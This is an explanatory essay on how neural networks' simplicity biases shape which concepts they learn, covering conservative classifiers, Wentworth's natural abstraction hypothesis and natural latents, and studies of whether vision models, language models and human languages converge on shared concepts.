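The wide setting still favoured simple concepts heavily. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it made the simplest ones about 10^25 times as probable as the average concept. This wasn't enough, because there are so many complex concepts. The number of concepts with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With the narrow setting, the probability of each one falls roughly as 2^(−K), and the two effects cancel:

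2^K concepts × 2^(−K) each = about the same total at every K

For example, there are about 2^60 times as many concepts with K = 90 as with K = 30, but each is about 2^60 times less probable. A network with random weights is therefore about as likely to compute a concept with K = 90 as one with K = 30. If a concept's probability falls more slowly than 2^(−K) as K increases, complex concepts together have most of the probability.

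A rough calculation shows why the cancellation matters for learning. Suppose K runs from 1 to 128 and the prior gives each value the same total weight. A concept unrelated to the target fits 64 examples by luck with probability 2^(−64), so after training all the unrelated concepts together retain a weight of about 2^(−64). A target with K = 30 has a weight of 2^(−30)/128, or 2^(−37), which is 134 million times as much. A target with K = 57 would only tie with the lucky concepts, and a more complex one would lose to them. (This ignores concepts that differ from the target on only a few unseen things, but choosing one of those does little harm.)

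The researchers also tried discarding every concept above a certain complexity. The learner that chose at random did best when this limit equalled the target's complexity, and made steadily more errors as they raised the limit. As long as the limit was high enough to include the target, it made little difference to networks with the narrow setting, because they rarely chose complex concepts anyway.

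Training starts from one random setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce errors, rather than drawing random weights until some fit. The trained networks still learned simple and complex concepts in roughly the proportions that the random-weight prior predicted, though training could in principle have favoured quite different concepts. An earlier study by some of the same authors found a similar match across many datasets and types of network. The match is only approximate, and Mingard and colleagues leave open whether the training method adds useful biases of its own. In networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs, drawing the starting weights from a wider range also led to worse generalisation. Those networks were too large for the full calculation, so the explanation for this result rests on their resemblance to the small network.

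These results support Belrose and Pope's claim that counting functions gives the wrong prediction, and Hubinger's claim that counting the right things gives a better one. They don't show how a network would classify a molecular smiley face, because the 64 test cases were the other half of the same 128 things.

### When the simple concept is the wrong one

A bias towards simplicity helps only if the target is simple by the network's standard, which can differ from ours. The parity rule, which accepts an input if it contains an even number of ones, has a short description, but transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have trouble learning it. People do too, and a parity rule on three attributes was the hardest of the six category types in the 1961 experiments by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins.

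*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. The parity of N bits has sensitivity N at every input, while a majority vote usually has sensitivity zero because one vote rarely changes the result.

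They prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly has some inputs of sensitivity zero once the inputs are long enough. If the transformer has L layers of width D, at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) inputs of length N have sensitivity zero. Parity has no such inputs. Some weight settings do compute it, but they have no volume in the space of all settings, much as a line has no area, so a random draw will almost surely miss them. A function picked at random from all functions on long inputs has an input of sensitivity zero only about 63% of the time, so the result for transformers isn't just a consequence of how common such inputs are among functions in general.

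The theorem is about random weights, so it doesn't directly apply to trained transformers. If training were exactly Bayesian, a function with a prior probability of zero would still have probability zero after any examples. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that training only resembles Bayesian updating, but their trained transformers failed on parity and reliably learned majority. The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long inputs, which may be longer than any used in practice. It rules out even the function that copies the first bit, which has a sensitivity of one on every input, but transformers easily learn that function at moderate lengths.

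Errors in the training data can also make the wrong concept look better than the right one. Suppose the target concept accepts an input only if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit in the training data has a 25% chance of having been flipped. When all three bits appear as 1, they were all 1 originally only 42% of the time (0.75³), so the best guess is "no" for every input. That rule is simpler than the target and makes fewer errors on the noisy data, but it is wrong about one in eight clean inputs.

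Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Trapped by Simplicity* that this problem is common. For random functions of a few bits, the best rule for noisy inputs is typically less sensitive than the target. Transformers trained on noisy inputs usually failed to learn such functions, although their accuracy on new noisy inputs was close to the best possible. As in the story of the tanks, a test on more data of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

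The transformers did better on parity and majority rules that depend on only a few of the bits. The target is also the best rule for noisy inputs when it is parity or the majority of an odd number of bits. When the target was the majority of five bits out of twenty, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, an older type of network with less bias towards simple functions. Some transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of twenty, which the theorem about very long inputs doesn't rule out.

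*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons, a simpler design, on parity rules of varying size. The transformers were better at ignoring noise, but the perceptrons improved more steadily on complex rules as they got more data. When the number of training steps was fixed, giving a transformer more distinct examples could lower its accuracy, because it learned more slowly. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

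### Staying inside the boundary

A designer who can't be sure that a system has learned the intended concept can try to make it accept only clear cases. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, explored this approach in an October 2015 post, *Conservative classifiers*. A conservative classifier for smiles would reject some real smiles to avoid accepting a molecular smiley face.

A simple conservative classifier accepts a new case only if every concept that fits the examples includes it. This would keep out the molecular smiley faces, since at least one concept that fits Yudkowsky's eleven labels excludes them. But if the classifier considers every possible concept, at least one that fits the labels will exclude the new real smile too, and the classifier will never accept anything it hasn't seen. To be useful, it therefore needs a bias about which new cases are ordinary enough to accept.

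*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, includes conservative concepts among eight open problems. Another is how to build a system that notices when its training data don't settle how to classify a new case, so that it can ask a person. This is easy for the tennis program but much harder for a large neural network, because nobody can list the concepts that fit the network's training data.

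## Whether different minds settle on the same concepts

Two learners can each favour a tiny share of conceptspace without favouring the same share. Suppose someone shuffles the descriptions among the 24 days of the tennis example and builds a second program with the same 109-rule format. Its bias is just as strong as the first program's, but apart from chance matches, the two programs share only the rules that accept every day, no day or a single day. The size of conceptspace therefore doesn't show whether people, animals and AI systems have similar biases.

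John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that different minds do mostly favour the same concepts, because of how the world is structured. He set out this "natural abstraction hypothesis" in April 2021, in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It combines three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary captures everything about the system that matters far away from it.
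- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many different kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries.

For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the machine responds to little more than its angle of rotation. The claims can fail separately. The world might allow short summaries that people don't use, and minds with different senses or tasks might need different summaries. John Maxwell suggested a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which several sets of concepts are useful but there are few enough of them that an AI would probably find some that match ours.

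### Learning a word from a few examples

People discussing the hypothesis have used Yudkowsky's vocabulary since at least December 2021. That month, one of them answered the objection that human definitions always have loopholes by saying that a definition only roughly points to a cluster in thingspace. The mean and covariance of a bell-shaped cluster describe it exactly, even though no box contains every point the cluster could produce.

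A year later, Wentworth used a count like Yudkowsky's to argue for the hypothesis itself. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to decide which one-megabyte images contain an apple, but toddlers can recognise apples after one to three examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all possible meanings of "apple" before they heard the word.

A commenter who linked to Yudkowsky's 2008 post calculated how far a neural network's design can narrow the set of possible functions. A network with a trillion 64-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(64 trillion) functions. Singling out one function in the full space takes 2^8,000,000 bits, so choosing the network supplies all but 64 trillion of them. Another commenter pointed out that toddlers also see many things that nobody names for them. Wentworth agreed that this experience helps a lot in learning what words mean. He added that most scenes contain no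 apples, so a parent who says "apple" when one is in view has already narrowed down the meaning a lot.

Parent and toddler end up with roughly the same meaning, which is evidence that they share this bias, since a few examples couldn't be enough unless both already favoured similar candidates. Parents and toddlers have the same kind of brain, but Wentworth notes that dogs and neural networks can also learn human words, usually from more examples.

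### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for a condition that would guarantee a match. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that appears in the agent's model but that the agent doesn't observe directly. These latents play the role of concepts. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

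- **Mediation:** given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that one observation reveals about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough on its own to work out Λ.

Temperature is their standard example. Someone can work out the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from the detailed state of either of two well-separated regions. Once they know the temperature, they learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other. Mediation is the same conditional independence that Davis used to explain why "dolphin" is a useful category.

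Suppose that Alice's latent and Bob's both satisfy mediation. According to the theorem, Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, we can use redundancy to write Alice's latent as f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's value determines Alice's.

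The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. Once he knows X₁, none of its remaining uncertainty can depend on X₂, because there is none, so mediation holds trivially. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ must determine her latent. Bob could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent too. Her latent therefore satisfies redundancy, which requires that each variable alone determine it.

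A small example shows how much of conceptspace these conditions exclude. Let s, a and b be independent coin flips, and let X₁ = (s, a) and X₂ = (s, b). There are 8 joint outcomes and so 256 concepts. Sixteen concepts depend only on X₁ and sixteen depend only on X₂. Only four are in both groups: "s is heads", "s is tails", the concept that includes every outcome and the concept that includes none. The last two are trivial and the first two make the same distinction, so redundancy leaves only that one. The value of s also satisfies mediation, because a and b are independent.

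Bob might prefer (s, a) as his latent. It satisfies mediation but isn't natural, because X₂ contains no information about a. Alice can still read s from it. But if she used (s, b) while Bob used (s, a), neither could fully translate the other's latent.

### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob have to divide their observations in the same way. The two observations above consist of the four bits s, a, s and b. If Alice and Bob instead put both copies of s in one observation and a and b in the other, the two observations are independent, so only a constant is natural and s no longer is.

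Exact natural latents are also rare. One exists only if the two observations always agree on some quantity and are independent once that quantity is fixed. Suppose the copy of s in X₂ is wrong 10% of the time. All 16 combinations of the four bits are then possible, so no quantity except a constant can be worked out with certainty from each observation separately. The copy in X₁ is still approximately natural, but Bob's latent may leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly half of what it contains. If the copy in X₂ is wrong only 1% of the time, this falls to 0.08 bits.

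Wentworth and Lorell prove that the guarantee weakens gradually like this. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Knowing one batch's result leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

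The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions may be the hardest to meet, since people want AI systems partly because they might predict better than people can. One critic, commenting on Wentworth's 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, argued that a powerful AI will aim for much lower prediction error than human concepts allow, and will need different concepts to achieve it. But Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the two observations in question. A physicist who accepts general relativity can still translate Newtonian concepts in situations where Newton's predictions are right.

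Even when all the assumptions hold, Bob may never use Alice's concept. If his latent is the position and speed of every molecule in one region of the gas, he could calculate the temperature but might never do so. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to use natural latents, because a natural latent contains the least information that still satisfies mediation. They offer this as an intuition without proving it, so experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems use natural latents.

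### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the proportion of the two sets of ten that match, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Better language models scored higher. Among 78 vision models compared separately, those that did well on more tasks were more like one another.

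The scores are low in absolute terms, though. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, report 0.135 for one pair of models, which is between one and two matching neighbours out of ten. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million images and captions instead of 1,024, the score fell to 0.008. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test, but pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they counted the nearest 1% as neighbours instead, agreement between images and text stayed about the same however many items they searched.

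Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. For example, a vision model may match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption to the same model of car in any pose. More detailed captions helped, but the benefit levelled off between 100 and 250 words. They also found that recent language models no longer followed the trend of better models scoring higher, at least when they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning.

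Poor captions may explain part of that last result. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model. On the Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with the vision model was 0.46. It was 0.66 on careful human-written descriptions, and still 0.59 after another model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement between vision and language models reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their results restore support for the trend but don't resolve the objection about finer distinctions.

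Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a different measure and found that networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. The random networks had learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their shared design. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that correcting for the effects of network size removed most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that the ten nearest items out of about a thousand still reflect only broad categories.

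*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence by testing how the shared structure affects a model's output. For each word, the researchers found the direction in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The directions in language and vision models roughly matched after a single rotation. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to part of an image inside a model that handles both images and text. This changed which object that model reported, but only in that part of the image. But the image-and-text model had also learned from text, so this test doesn't compare language with vision alone.

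These experiments cannot easily show whether the networks agree because of the structure of the world or because of the habits of people. The networks learned from text that people wrote and from images that were mostly photographs people chose to take, so human concepts had already shaped the data. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would be enough to produce agreement about broad categories.

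### Do languages converge?

A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post thought the strong form of the hypothesis was "pretty much false", because languages, cultures and even academic fields come up with different abstractions although human brains are nearly identical. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) measured how large such differences are across 35 languages. The study used Wikipedia articles in each language, and 38,500 English essays by people who had grown up speaking those languages. The researchers estimated how close in meaning each pair of words was by looking at the words that appear around them, then checked whether pairs close in one language were also close in another.

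Languages were more alike in how words relate within a domain, such as foods or parts of the body, than in how the domains relate to each other. They were also more alike for concrete words than for abstract ones. When Lewis and colleagues sorted words into ten groups by concreteness, a group's concreteness correlated with its similarity across languages at 0.82 for Wikipedia and 0.78 for the essays. Even basic words like "water" and "sun" varied somewhat in meaning, and for 20 of 22 such words, the meanings were more similar in languages spoken closer together.

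This supports the hypothesis for things that people can see and touch, and counts against it for concepts like justice. But the method measures which words people associate with each other, not which things they apply a word to. Speakers of two languages could apply their words for "water" to exactly the same things and still associate water with different ideas.

### Yudkowsky's view, and human values

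Yudkowsky doubts that an AI's concepts will match ours where it matters most. In 2022 he described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", with thoughts that wouldn't translate well into human ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth took this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis and put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at 10–20%.

In a more moderate reply, Yudkowsky said he expects some match between AI and human concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find an AI with distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less of a match for concepts about possible actions, and the least for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that experiences nothing like effort might lack the concept "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by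 how well each of seven methods works on them.

He considers human values heavily reflective. As a commenter explained, much of what people want concerns their own feelings and their control over their own futures, whereas a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the universe has a goal that barely refers to itself. In response to the 2021 discussion, Wentworth put at least 85% probability on both the hypothesis being true and the things people care about being natural abstractions. He was less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

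A concept that depends on human minds could still be natural for anything that has to predict humans. One commenter expects AI systems to represent human values because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do. In a later reply to Yudkowsky, Wentworth similarly says that an AI might well have the concept "easy for a human to understand" but wouldn't use it in its own thinking as a person does. Yudkowsky suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether current methods can point an AI at any intended goal, even if it has the right concept. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about this, because he doesn't expect those methods to do so reliably either.

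The redundancy condition suggests that an AI would be most likely to find the human values that separate sources of evidence about people all reveal. People often say they want one thing and choose another, and different people want different things. A wish to avoid pain might qualify because it shows up almost everywhere, but a value that one culture holds and another rejects would not.
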